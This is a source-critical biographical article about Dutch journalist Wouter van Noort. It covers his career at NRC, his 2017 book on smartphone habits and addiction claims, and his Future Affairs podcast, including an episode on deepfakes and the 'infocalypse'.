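# Wouter van Noort: the career of a Dutch technology journalist

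## Education, early jobs and posts at NRC

Wouter van Noort (born 1985) is a Dutch journalist who has worked mainly for the newspaper NRC. He wrote there about technology and economics, published a book about the smartphone in 2017, *Is daar iemand?* ("Is anybody there?"), and presented the podcast Future Affairs with Jessica van der Schalk. He later moved to the paper's opinion desk. Much of his public work is now about climate and ecology.

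NRC is a national daily that for decades appeared as NRC Handelsblad. It was formed from two older papers, the Algemeen Handelsblad of 1828 and the Nieuwe Rotterdamse Courant of 1844, and its front page of 25 October still named both (NRC Handelsblad, 2024). *Het succes van een kwaliteitskrant* (2012), Van der Hoeven's Leiden dissertation, traces the merged paper's history from its first issue on 1 October 1970. Its sister edition, nrc.next, was aimed at younger readers. Rob Wijnberg became editor-in-chief of nrc.next in 2010, the youngest head of a national daily according to VPRO's page *Rob Wijnberg*. The two newsrooms merged in 2015 under René Moerland. In 2019 the staff nominated Moerland as editor-in-chief of NRC Handelsblad, nrc.next and the website nrc.nl, according to inct.nl's *René Moerland nieuwe hoofdredacteur NRC Media* (2019).

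Accounts of Van Noort mention several kinds of newsroom job. A beat reporter writes news and interviews about one field, such as technology. A desk editor assigns stories to reporters and edits them. A columnist argues a personal view under a fixed byline, while an opinion editor chooses and edits other people's arguments and need not publish their own. One person can do two of these jobs at once. The Dutch word *redacteur* can mean either a staff reporter or an editor. The head of a desk is the *chef*, a post Moerland had held on the foreign, domestic and political desks, among others. The NRC website had separate menu entries for Opinion, Columnists, and Tech and Media on the page of NRC Handelsblad's *belangrijker dan de maanlanding* (November 2019).

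### Studies, Elsevier and NOS

Van Noort's education is the least documented part of his career. He has a background in political science and business studies, according to The Org's *Wouter van Noort*, an undated profile on a website that publishes companies' organisation charts. The profile lists no degree, year or place of study, and it mentions Leiden University only as a place where he has taught.

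A better source for his first jobs is De Bezige Bij's *Wouter van Noort*, a short author biography from the publishing house that holds the world rights to *Is daar iemand?*. It announces the book for April, so it was written no later than spring 2017. By then Van Noort had worked for Elsevier, the Dutch weekly news magazine (not the scientific publisher of the same name), and for NOS, the public broadcaster's news organisation. The publisher's page for the book, De Bezige Bij's *Is Anybody There?*, uses the same biography, so it is not independent evidence. Neither page gives dates or job titles for Elsevier and NOS. Elsevier is listed first, but he may not have worked there first.

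### Technology and economics at NRC

The same biography places Van Noort at NRC Handelsblad by the spring of 2017, writing about technology and economics. This is the earliest firm date for him at the paper. An awkward line in The Org's profile suggests an earlier start, listing him as "Chief Opinion Desk at NRC Media since 2015".

Van Noort probably joined the company in 2015, and the profile probably attaches his latest title to that year. Read literally, the line puts him in charge of the opinion pages in the year he turned thirty. But about two years later, when De Bezige Bij introduced him to foreign buyers as a first-time author, it mentioned only that he wrote about technology and economics. The publisher would have had every reason to add that he ran a department of a national newspaper. The profile's wording also fits a joining date, since NRC Media is the name of the company and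 not of a desk. This is a reading of one undated profile, so the date is not certain.

If that is right, Van Noort joined NRC in the year the NRC Handelsblad and nrc.next newsrooms merged. The publisher's label "NRC Handelsblad" would then be little help in telling which of the two titles printed his work.

"Technology editor" is a doubtful title for Van Noort in these years. The publisher De Bezige Bij named his subjects but gave him no rank, and BookBeat, an audiobook and e-book service, describes him only as an NRC journalist in its blurb for *Is daar iemand?*. The title could easily come from translating *redacteur*, a Dutch word that can refer to a journalist who doesn't edit other people's work. It is safer to call him a reporter on technology and economics, which describes his work without implying a rank.

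His byline has also appeared outside NRC. Journa's *Wouter van Noort*, a page in an index of journalists' articles, lists 428 pieces under his name. Besides NRC, the outlets include three regional dailies (Friesch Dagblad, De Limburger and Dagblad van het Noorden), the Flemish newspaper De Standaard, the current-affairs programme EenVandaag and Psychologie Magazine. One entry, for Dagblad van het Noorden, is dated 1 February 2025. These listings don't show that he held a job at any of the other outlets, because newspapers reprint each other's articles and an index of bylines doesn't separate reprints from commissions.

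### The opinion desk

By the autumn of 2025 his job description had changed, and *Who is Wouter van Noort?* (Freeman, 2025) called him a columnist and opinion editor at NRC. Freeman arranges partnerships at Favikon, a company that ranks people on social media, and wrote the profile partly to interest brands in working with van Noort. The profile is therefore a weak source for almost any judgement of him, but a job title is easier to get right. Freeman and The Org agree on his department, though both may have taken it from the same online profile of his.

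The two sources differ slightly on his rank. "Chief Opinion Desk" looks like a literal translation of *chef opinie*, the person who runs the desk, while "opinion editor" could mean that person or any other editor there. Both sources therefore place him on the opinion desk, but only one supports the claim that he has led it. Only Freeman lists him as a columnist, without a starting date for the column.

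The move happened between the spring of 2017 and 28 October 2025, the date of Freeman's profile. Bol-an.nl's *over hoop gesproken met kees klomp en wouter van noort uitverkocht* (2025), the notice for a public conversation on 3 February 2025, does not narrow that range. It describes Van Noort as a journalist and programme maker who writes for NRC about a better future, and does not mention the opinion desk. But the organiser had little reason to mention his editing duties when promoting an evening about hope, and he could have been writing and editing at the same time.

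For late 2026 his position is undocumented; Freeman's description, by then more than a year old, is the latest with a date.

### Lecturing, moderating and the turn towards ecology

Van Noort was already a regular speaker before the book came out. De Bezige Bij's biography of him said he was often invited to speak, for example at Leiden University and on the popular television talk show De Wereld Draait Door. The Org lists him as a guest lecturer on sustainability and media at Leiden and Delft University of Technology. Neither source lists a university post.

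The evidence for his work as a moderator also comes from The Org. The headline of his profile there presents him as a moderator and speaker in Dutch and English, and lists venues including TEDx, the John Adams Institute (an Amsterdam forum for American speakers), the Brainwash Festival and Dutch Design Week. The text below the headline refers to "TED conferences" instead of "tedx", but the headline supports only TEDx events, which local organisers run under licence from TED. The profile also lists him as a participant in the World Economic Forum, but gives no year or role.

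According to the same profile, Van Noort founded two initiatives, Symbiotic Shift and Transcend, the second of which The Org calls a community initiative. The profile doesn't include their founding dates, members or activities. The name Symbiotic Shift suggests an ecological theme, and the profile lists ecology and complexity as his areas of expertise, but the name is weak evidence of what the initiative does.

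The change in his subjects is better documented than the organisations. In 2017 his publisher described his field as technology and economics. In June 2022 the think tank FreedomLab listed Future Affairs as a series of conversations with pioneers and thinkers who want a better future, which is broader than technology but does not single out climate. The February 2025 evening was part of a monthly series in which Kees Klomp interviews leaders in the transition to a new economy. Its notice named climate change, the ecological crisis and the green transition among the things Van Noort was trying to understand with his readers and listeners. Eight months later, Freeman's profile described sustainable cities and biodiversity as causes he defends, and gave his posts on air pollution, reforestation and the rebuilding of Paris as examples.

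Some of that evidence concerns LinkedIn more than the newspaper. He had more than 120,000 followers there in early 2025, according to bol-an.nl, and what he posts to them may differ from what he writes or edits for NRC. Technology also remained among his listed subjects. The February 2025 notice listed technological change alongside climate change, and Freeman still included digital ethics that October.

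## The 2017 book on smartphones

Van Noort published *Is daar iemand?* while he was reporting on technology and economics for NRC. The 224-page non-fiction book is subtitled *hoe de smartphone ons leven beheerst* ("how the smartphone governs our life"). He wanted to find out how the phone affects people's relationships, work and happiness. According to his publisher, De Bezige Bij, he examined his own phone use and its effect on his life, interviewed thinkers in psychology, economics and technology, and visited some of the world's most powerful technology companies, which the publisher doesn't name.

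In the week the book appeared, Van Noort read a column about his own obsession with technology at a John Adams Institute event. The main guest was Adam Alter of New York University, whose book *Irresistible* describes how technology companies make their products hard to put down.

Worry about phones was already common. The New York Review of Books had cited a British study in which people checked their phones 221 times a day, about once every 4.3 minutes. In a 2015 Gallup survey, 61% of people said they checked their phones less often than others they knew. People tend to underestimate their own use, so an author has good reason to examine his own. Some of the best-known criticism from inside the industry came after the book. In November 2017, according to Prospect, Facebook's first president, Sean Parker, accused the network of exploiting human vulnerability.

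### How the phone holds attention

*Democratie, deugden, docentschap* (Wiersma, 2023), a Leiden doctoral thesis about teachers and democracy, quotes several passages from the book, with page numbers, that together outline Van Noort's explanation.

On page 87, a young woman called Barbra comes across an online photo of a place where she wants to go on holiday. She clicks on it and lands on Pinterest, a site for collecting pictures, where she finds others that interest her. The photo is the trigger, the click is the action and the new pictures are the reward. Van Noort writes that the mere promise of that reward makes her produce dopamine, which he calls a happiness hormone. She starts to visit Pinterest more often, and soon she can scroll for 45 minutes looking for the next reward.

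Barbra comes from *Hooked*, a 2014 guide for product designers by the American author Nir Eyal. Van Noort was in effect using the industry's manual as evidence against the industry. The fourth step in Eyal's model is investment, in which the user saves pictures or adds friends and then has a reason to come back to them.

The habit becomes stronger when the reward is unpredictable. Van Noort explains this on page 94 with an experiment by the psychologist B.F. Skinner, who fed pigeons for pecking at a piece of plexiglass. When the food came at set intervals, from one second to several minutes, the pigeons soon learned the pattern. When Skinner made the intervals random, the most extreme birds pecked several times a second for more than 16 hours. E-mail is unpredictable in the same way, so people keep checking it. The comparison explains the checking, but the 16 hours don't show how strongly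 people are drawn to e-mail, because Skinner's pigeons were hungry and had little else to do.

A phone can also distract someone who isn't using it. Van Noort drew on the Dutch attention researcher Stefan van der Stigchel, who compares concentration to an adjustable spotlight. A phone in the pocket widens the beam, because its owner stays a little occupied with the possibility of new information. The passage on page 48 compares this to Friday-afternoon drinks, where a hungry guest watching for a plate of *bitterballen*, a deep-fried snack, follows the conversation less well. The constant possibility of something new on the Facebook app distracts a phone's owner in the same way.

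Multitasking makes matters worse. Van Noort wrote that this is one of the few things psychologists agree on, and that doing several tasks at once is as much a fantasy as turning iron into gold. People lose energy and concentration each time they switch. He also cited research in which people's IQ scores fell while they multitasked. A score from someone doing another task mostly reflects the distraction, so the drop is less alarming than it sounds.

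Van Noort described the Habit Summit, a yearly conference at Stanford University where directors of LinkedIn and the workplace messaging service Slack shared their methods in 2016. Posters there advertised "three steps" to get users hooked and advice on taking users from a competitor. Wiersma treats the passage as confirmation that the addictive effect is deliberate. The posters are good evidence that designers wanted to form habits, but much weaker evidence that the methods worked as well as the organisers promised, because the slogans were advertising to a paying audience. Participants at Eyal's conference in April 2017 each paid up to $1,700, according to The Guardian's *Our minds can be hijacked*.

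In the last step, companies make money by selling people's time and attention to advertisers. In this attention economy, a longer session is worth more to the company whether or not the user enjoys it. Wiersma's own explanation, given in notes beside the quotations from Van Noort, is that more viewing gives advertisers more chances to influence people, and that time in an app also produces data the company can sell.

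Van Noort came closest to explaining the financial side himself in an interview, *Zondagochtend pistolets, en dan aan de slag met de seksrobot* (Selfslagh, 2018). It opened a series on technology in the Belgian newspaper De Morgen, with Van Noort as one of six regular experts. He told the story of Tristan Harris, a designer at Google who was supposed to help product developers work responsibly. Harris gave up after three years because Google's business model kept taking precedence over his ethical standards. Van Noort said he would gladly pay for Google's services in return for privacy, but worried that only the well-off would then have it.

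Selfslagh, like Wiersma, writes loosely of companies selling personal data. Google and Facebook mostly keep the data and sell advertisers the chance to reach particular kinds of user. Either way, companies have an incentive to keep people on the service longer, because that brings in more data and more advertising.

### Algorithms and artificial intelligence

The clearest account of the book's discussion of algorithms is a sentence from the magazine Elsevier that De Bezige Bij reprints on its sales page. The reviewer pointed to the way Facebook can use algorithms to manipulate how people feel. The reviewer also credited data with preventing heart attacks, but warned that it might one day make decisions by people redundant. Robert Went of the Scientific Council for Government Policy, which advises the Dutch government, called the book fun but found its treatment of artificial intelligence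 disconcerting.

The remark about emotions probably refers to an experiment that Facebook ran on 689,003 users for a week in January 2012. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014. Facebook left some of friends' positive posts out of one group's feeds and some of their negative posts out of another's. Users who saw fewer positive posts then wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and the opposite happened in the other group. The largest effect was about 0.02 standard deviations, which is too small to notice in one person, and the words people post are only a rough measure of how they feel. The experiment supports the claim that a feed can shift emotional expression, but "manipulate" suggests a much stronger effect than the researchers found.

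The heart attacks and the redundant decisions are harder to judge. Elsevier's reviewer doesn't mention which devices or studies Van Noort had in mind.

Nine months after publication, Van Noort sounded less gloomy than some of the book's admirers, such as the philosopher Hans Schnitzler, who had praised its "data-dystopian rumbling". When Selfslagh asked the experts whether Google was shrinking people's minds, Van Noort answered that one should count the brain and its tools together. By that measure people know more than they used to, even if the brain alone handles less. He thought technology had made people healthier, richer and happier over three centuries. He also thought society was still in its digital puberty, when people do unwise things such as playing Candy Crush for hours.

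He did worry that phones harm concentration, because he thought original ideas need deep focus followed by idling, and the phone interferes with both. He said he had attended the World Economic Forum in Davos in the previous two years and had seen everyone tapping on a phone during meetings. (The Org lists his participation without a year. His remark gives rough dates, but not his role.) He also told Selfslagh that he had long considered privacy dead, but that the European Union's new data protection law, which took effect in May 2018, had made him more hopeful.

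### The claim of a collective addiction

The publisher's Dutch and English descriptions of the book differ on addiction. The Dutch description, which BookBeat carries, refers to growing signs that smartphone behaviour has features of a collective addiction. According to De Bezige Bij's English version, the behaviour has "all the characteristics" of one. The English version also states that people spend more time on Facebook than on eating, while the Dutch wording is *almost* more. The English page was meant to interest foreign publishers, so the milder Dutch wording is probably closer to the book.

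Van Noort told Selfslagh that no industry apart from tobacco so openly made people addicted to its products, and that developers in Silicon Valley used tricks from gambling. Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, found the tobacco comparison reasonable, since both industries make their products addictive on purpose to earn more. Katleen Gabriels, who taught philosophy and ethics in Eindhoven, objected that smartphones don't cause cancer. She also warned against the word "addiction", because people go on Facebook partly to be with their friends.

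Van Noort's claim had little formal support in psychiatry in 2017. The American Psychiatric Association's manual, DSM-5, recognised gambling disorder as an addiction without a drug, but listed internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study. The World Health Organization has since added gaming disorder to its classification, ICD-11, which came into force in 2022. Neither manual contains a diagnosis of smartphone addiction. Geert Dom, a psychiatrist and addiction expert at the University of Antwerp, said in a 2024 article on Rijke Teksten that psychiatry still had no definition of it. He did consider it a danger that apps play on people's impulses and keep stimulating the brain's reward system.

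Without a definition, estimates vary widely. Alter's *Irresistible* cites a study in which up to 40% of people had some form of internet-based addiction, but that figure also covers e-mail, gaming and pornography. In the article that quotes Dom, 43% of young people call themselves addicted to their smartphone. Wiersma puts the number of young people with a real internet addiction at about 20,000 and describes it as a marginal phenomenon. These sources count different things, and people who call themselves addicted don't necessarily have a disorder that needs treatment. "Collective" is the weak part of the phrase, because a habit that nearly everyone shares can be a mere nuisance for most people and still make very few of them ill.

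Van der Stigchel, the researcher behind the spotlight comparison, preferred to call phone use a "solid habit" rather than an addiction. He argued in a student podcast of DUB, Utrecht University's news site, that the body doesn't lack anything when the phone is gone, and that people usually manage to break the habit with effort and time, whereas alcohol and drugs are much harder to give up. He conceded that excessive phone use would count as an addiction if the word meant anything that takes over a person's life. His description fits the steps in Van Noort's own account, since a trigger, an action and a reward are enough to explain a habit.

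The term "happiness hormone" now seems less accurate, because researchers tend to connect dopamine more with wanting something than with enjoying it. In an interview with the American broadcaster NPR, carried by Michigan Public (2026), Michaeleen Doucleff, who wrote a popular book about children and screens, said it is a misconception that screens make children happy and that they often take pleasure away. An interview about a parenting book is weak evidence, but the distinction between wanting and enjoying improves Van Noort's story, because Barbra's 45 minutes of scrolling look more like craving than happiness.

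In 2025, Noah Castelo and colleagues published a randomised trial in PNAS Nexus that gave better evidence on what phones do to people. They asked 467 adults to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Calls and text messages still worked, and participants could go online on a computer. One group started at once and the other two weeks later, so the researchers could compare them. The block improved mental health, well-being and sustained attention, the last measured with a computer task, and 91% of participants improved on at least one of the three. Participants spent more time meeting others in person, exercising and being outdoors, which explained part of the gain.

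Many participants in the trial did not keep the block on for the full two weeks, and all of them knew when their phones were offline, so their expectations may have led them to report better moods. With three outcomes, some people would also improve on at least one by chance. Still, the result supports Van Noort's warning that constant access harms concentration and well-being. It doesn't prove addiction, because people can also feel better after giving up an ordinary bad habit.

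### Reception and other books

De Bezige Bij's page, which is meant to sell translation rights, carries eight short endorsements, all favourable. De Volkskrant called the book a fascinating look at Silicon Valley's "addiction industry", and the website Vance.nl called it a bible for smartphone addicts. One endorsement comes from Elsevier and another from Casper Meijer, who hosted a technology podcast at NOS. Both have a connection with Van Noort's earlier employers, which is a reason to give their praise less weight, though it doesn't make the praise insincere. Because the publisher chose the endorsements, they can't show what critical reviewers thought.

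The radio maker Luuk Heezen used the book's finding that app developers do everything they can to hook users as the starting point for an item on 2Doc about how this works and what listeners could do about it. *Wat is de invloed van smartphones op je relatie*, an advice article from the Dutch Christian broadcaster EO, recommends the book to couples, along with tips such as turning the screen grey. Wiersma made the most serious use of it, as a source for a philosophical thesis arguing that distraction weakens citizens. But Wiersma mostly accepts Van Noort's examples without testing them, so the thesis is better evidence of the book's reach than of its accuracy.

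*Is daar iemand?* is the only book by Van Noort on record. De Bezige Bij called it his debut and lists no other title on his author page, but the text of that page dates from 2017, so he may have published another since.

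## Future Affairs and the move into artificial intelligence

At NRC, Van Noort founded Future Affairs, a digital section about possible futures, with a broader scope than his technology beat. It had a podcast, a weekly newsletter, an online community and live events, according to Digital Society School's *Episode 1*, an interview with him in an Amsterdam podcast series about social change.

The interview is undated, but Van Noort mentioned news from that day that Volvo was giving its staff worldwide almost half a year of parental leave. Volvo Cars announced such a policy at the end of March 2021, so all four parts of Future Affairs existed by then. The project probably began before the pandemic, because Van Noort connected its name with the pre-pandemic years, when he saw systems failing while most people still thought such trouble was far in the future.

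The think tank FreedomLab lists the podcast under 22 June 2022 in *In The Media*, its list of staff work for other outlets. That is more than a year after the interview, so Future Affairs can't have begun then. The date may mark the start of a season or when Jessica van der Schalk joined.

Van der Schalk worked at FreedomLab, and much of her earlier public work was about how people think. On the radio station BNR in January 2020, she discussed logic as a basis for coding and argued that fake news and information overload demand more critical thinking. That April, NRC interviewed her about doing philosophy with children. In July she and four FreedomLab colleagues explored four scenarios for the world after the coronavirus, in a video for Felix Meritis, an Amsterdam cultural centre where Future Affairs also recorded.

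Working with scenarios means comparing several possible futures instead of predicting one. Van Noort described his own work similarly, saying that he laid out possible scenarios and looked for places where people were already building them. FreedomLab presents the podcast as conversations that Van Noort and Van der Schalk held together. But the Digital Society School credits only Van Noort with founding Future Affairs, so Van der Schalk was probably a co-presenter of the podcast and not a co-founder of the whole section.

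### How an episode worked

In an episode, both presenters put one large question to one or two guests who had an answer to propose. Episodes usually lasted between 35 and 52 minutes. Ruben Pest produced the programme, sometimes with separate editors. The podcast also brought readers to the newsletter, since NRC used episode descriptions to invite listeners to subscribe.

The original release dates are uncertain. Podcast directories date at least five episodes, on subjects as different as quantum physics and climate engineering, to 9 August 2024. NRC is unlikely to have first released them all on one day, because the programme needed guests, editing and in one case a live audience. It more probably uploaded its back catalogue again that summer. The directories take their dates from the same feed, so their agreement doesn't confirm the date.

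It is also uncertain when Future Affairs ended. The latest item in its feed, from 9 September 2024, is a one-minute promotion for another NRC podcast, *Zo simpel is het niet* ("It's not that simple"). That podcast, in which Marike Stellinga and Maarten Schinkel discuss economics, started three days later, according to Retriever's *Zo simpel is het niet*. Publishers often advertise new podcasts in the feeds of existing ones, whether dormant or still running, so Future Affairs may have stopped well before September 2024 or only paused.

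### Upheaval, climate and art

The historian Philipp Blom was the guest in NRC's *De grootste omwenteling in 3.000 jaar?* (2024) ("The greatest upheaval in 3,000 years?"). He had studied how wars, pandemics and changes in climate transformed earlier societies. He concluded that the present way of life is unsustainable and that humanity should prepare for a *geestbeving*, a "mind-quake", in which people's basic ideas about the world collapse.

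History supports part of this. Societies have changed their beliefs under pressure, and it would be odd if a changing climate left modern societies' beliefs untouched. It is much harder to show that the coming change will be the greatest in three thousand years, because a historian who studies famous upheavals leaves out the crises that changed little. The 3,000-year figure comes from an NRC headline with a question mark, so it is not necessarily Blom's finding, and it is not evidence of what Van Noort thought.

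Another episode was about whether geo-engineering, or deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate, could be an "emergency brake" for climate change. One example is spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The comparison with a brake is only partly right, because this would cool the planet only while the spraying continued. The carbon dioxide would stay in the air, and temperatures would rise quickly if the spraying stopped.

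The Dutch artist and designer Daan Roosegaarde was the subject of an episode on whether art could help rescue the future. The topic has little to do with smartphones or Silicon Valley, and it fits the turn towards ecology in Van Noort's other work. Except for Blom's episode, NRC's descriptions give questions and guests but rarely a conclusion.

### From scenarios to consciousness

One season of the podcast was about consciousness. NRC announced that Van Noort and Van der Schalk would explore "deeper questions about consciousness and experiences", with insights from science and philosophy. In the announcement, NRC named no guests and didn't say whether the season would cover machine consciousness.

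The 2021 interview helps to explain why an economics and technology journalist would choose this subject. Van Noort told the hosts, Carola Verschoor and Marco van Hout, that he was moving from journalism about futures and scenarios towards "inner transformation journalism". He had just started Transcend, a weekly newsletter about purpose and meaning.

He began his argument with the pandemic, which he compared to the contrast fluid doctors use in scans, because it had made visible changes that were already under way. It had also shown how closely systems depend on each other, since a government that closes schools to stop an infection also creates educational and psychological problems. And people had learned that they could leave systems they had taken for granted, such as office hours, commuting and conventional schooling.

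Turning to the individual, he argued that people are part of the systems they complain about, so those systems will change only if people change how they see their own place in them. He called this a new level of consciousness and admitted that it might sound "a bit vague and spiritual".

His own evidence doesn't support the conclusion well. Volvo's parental leave was one of his examples of a better future that had already arrived, but a company can introduce leave by changing its rules, and employees don't need a new view of themselves to take it. A change in attitudes may well have made the policy more likely, but the new rules may also have changed attitudes, and the example doesn't show which came first.

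Van Noort also used cryptocurrency as an example. He acknowledged its flaws and the harm it did to the environment, but he thought it had produced exciting ideas about organising finance, and that its investors had learned they could leave the existing financial system. Most of them had hardly left it, however, since they typically bought their coins with money from a bank and kept them with a commercial exchange.

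Van Noort also listed broad shifts from control to trust, from masculine to feminine values, from mind to heart, and from centralised to decentralised organisations. He conceded that trend watchers had been presenting the same list for years, but felt that it now resonated differently. He believed that society was close to a tipping point, after which the good developments would grow exponentially, but he gave no measure of how close. His advice to look "in the right places" for signs of this future is a weak method, because someone who looks only in promising places will find promising things regardless of what is happening elsewhere.

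Van Noort called himself "the most pessimistic optimist you will ever meet" because he feared that things might get worse before they improved.

In the interview, Van Noort also expressed doubt about his speciality, because he had come to believe that thinking too much about the past or the future causes suffering and that only the present exists. He still saw a reason for journalism about the future, since later generations will have a present of their own and people alive today owe them a decent one. He recommended *The Good Ancestor* by the philosopher Roman Krznaric, which discusses the Indigenous American idea of seventh-generation thinking. On this view, people are stewards of the land and not merely its users, because they belong to nature.

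He described his role as a journalist as modest, seeing himself as a curator of ideas who tries to "amplify the good and expose the bad". He said he would keep looking critically at misbehaving companies and at leaders who cling to old methods for personal gain. The Org also describes him as a curator for Future Affairs. Curating ideas can conflict with exposing wrongdoing. A curator chooses people because their ideas seem promising, which makes it harder to question them as sharply as a reporter would question a company.

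In 2021, Van Noort mostly used "consciousness" to mean people's awareness of their connection with each other and with nature. Philosophers and neuroscientists more often use it to mean subjective experience, such as what it is like to feel pain or see red. NRC's mention of "experiences" suggests that the season included the scientific question of subjective experience, which goes beyond his hopes for social change.

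### The infocalypse and artificial intelligence

Van Noort had already written about artificial intelligence in his 2017 book, but it did not come up in the 2021 interview, even though the conversation was about the future and one of the hosts had co-founded a school for digital society. The podcast came closest to AI in NRC's *Future Affairs LIVE* (2024), an episode recorded before an audience at Felix Meritis. It was about the "infocalypse", a situation in which all information is suspect. According to the programme's description, many researchers believed that social media bubbles, manipulation and deepfakes (fake images, sound or video made with AI) were leading society there.

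A deepfake does harm in two ways. Some people believe the fake, and once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on a real recording can dismiss it as fake. The second effect makes *all* information suspect, and it requires more than better forgeries. People must also have lost the sources they would normally trust to tell them which recording is real.

The presenters asked their two guests how to repair the internet. Catarina Dutilh Novaes is a professor of philosophy at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam whose research covers argumentation and trust. Sebastiaan van der Lans founded the start-up WordProof and the European initiative Trusted Web, and NRC introduced him as a blockchain pioneer.

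WordProof timestamped online content. Software calculates a short code, or hash, from the exact text of a page and stores it on a blockchain, a shared record that is very difficult to alter. If someone later changes even one letter, the new text produces a different code, so a reader can tell that the page no longer matches the version the publisher registered.

Timestamping is useful against secret editing, and it can help a publisher show when a text already existed. But it doesn't show that the text is true, and even a deepfake can have a valid timestamp. The method also helps little if readers don't trust the publisher. The question of trust is closer to Dutilh Novaes's field, since people rarely check a claim from scratch and usually decide whom to believe.

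The researchers NRC mentioned had warned of an infocalypse, and the technical remedy was Van der Lans's field. Van Noort and Van der Schalk presented the discussion, so the episode shows that Van Noort took the subject seriously but not which answer he preferred.

The description doesn't mention ChatGPT or other chatbots. That would fit a recording from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, although a short description could easily leave them out. By January 2024, Sebastiaan Crul and Pim Korsten, two of Van der Schalk's colleagues at FreedomLab, were using the same word to discuss generative AI. On the Dutch channel De Nieuwe Wereld, they asked whether an infocalypse was coming. They also discussed whether Silicon Valley's talk of AI doom distracts from abuses that are already happening, and how algorithms might affect people's command of language. Van Noort did not take part, so the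 discussion is not evidence of his opinions.

As of late 2026, the technical side of the warning looks right. Convincing fake voices and videos are cheap to make, and chatbots can produce false text in any quantity. The larger prediction, that people would come to suspect all information, has not fully come true. People still rely on some sources, and many now ask AI systems their questions, which can mean trusting a doubtful source too much.

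No signed NRC article by Van Noort about AI has been found, nor any statement from him on losing control of AI or slowing its development. He may well have written about AI, since Journa lists hundreds of his articles.
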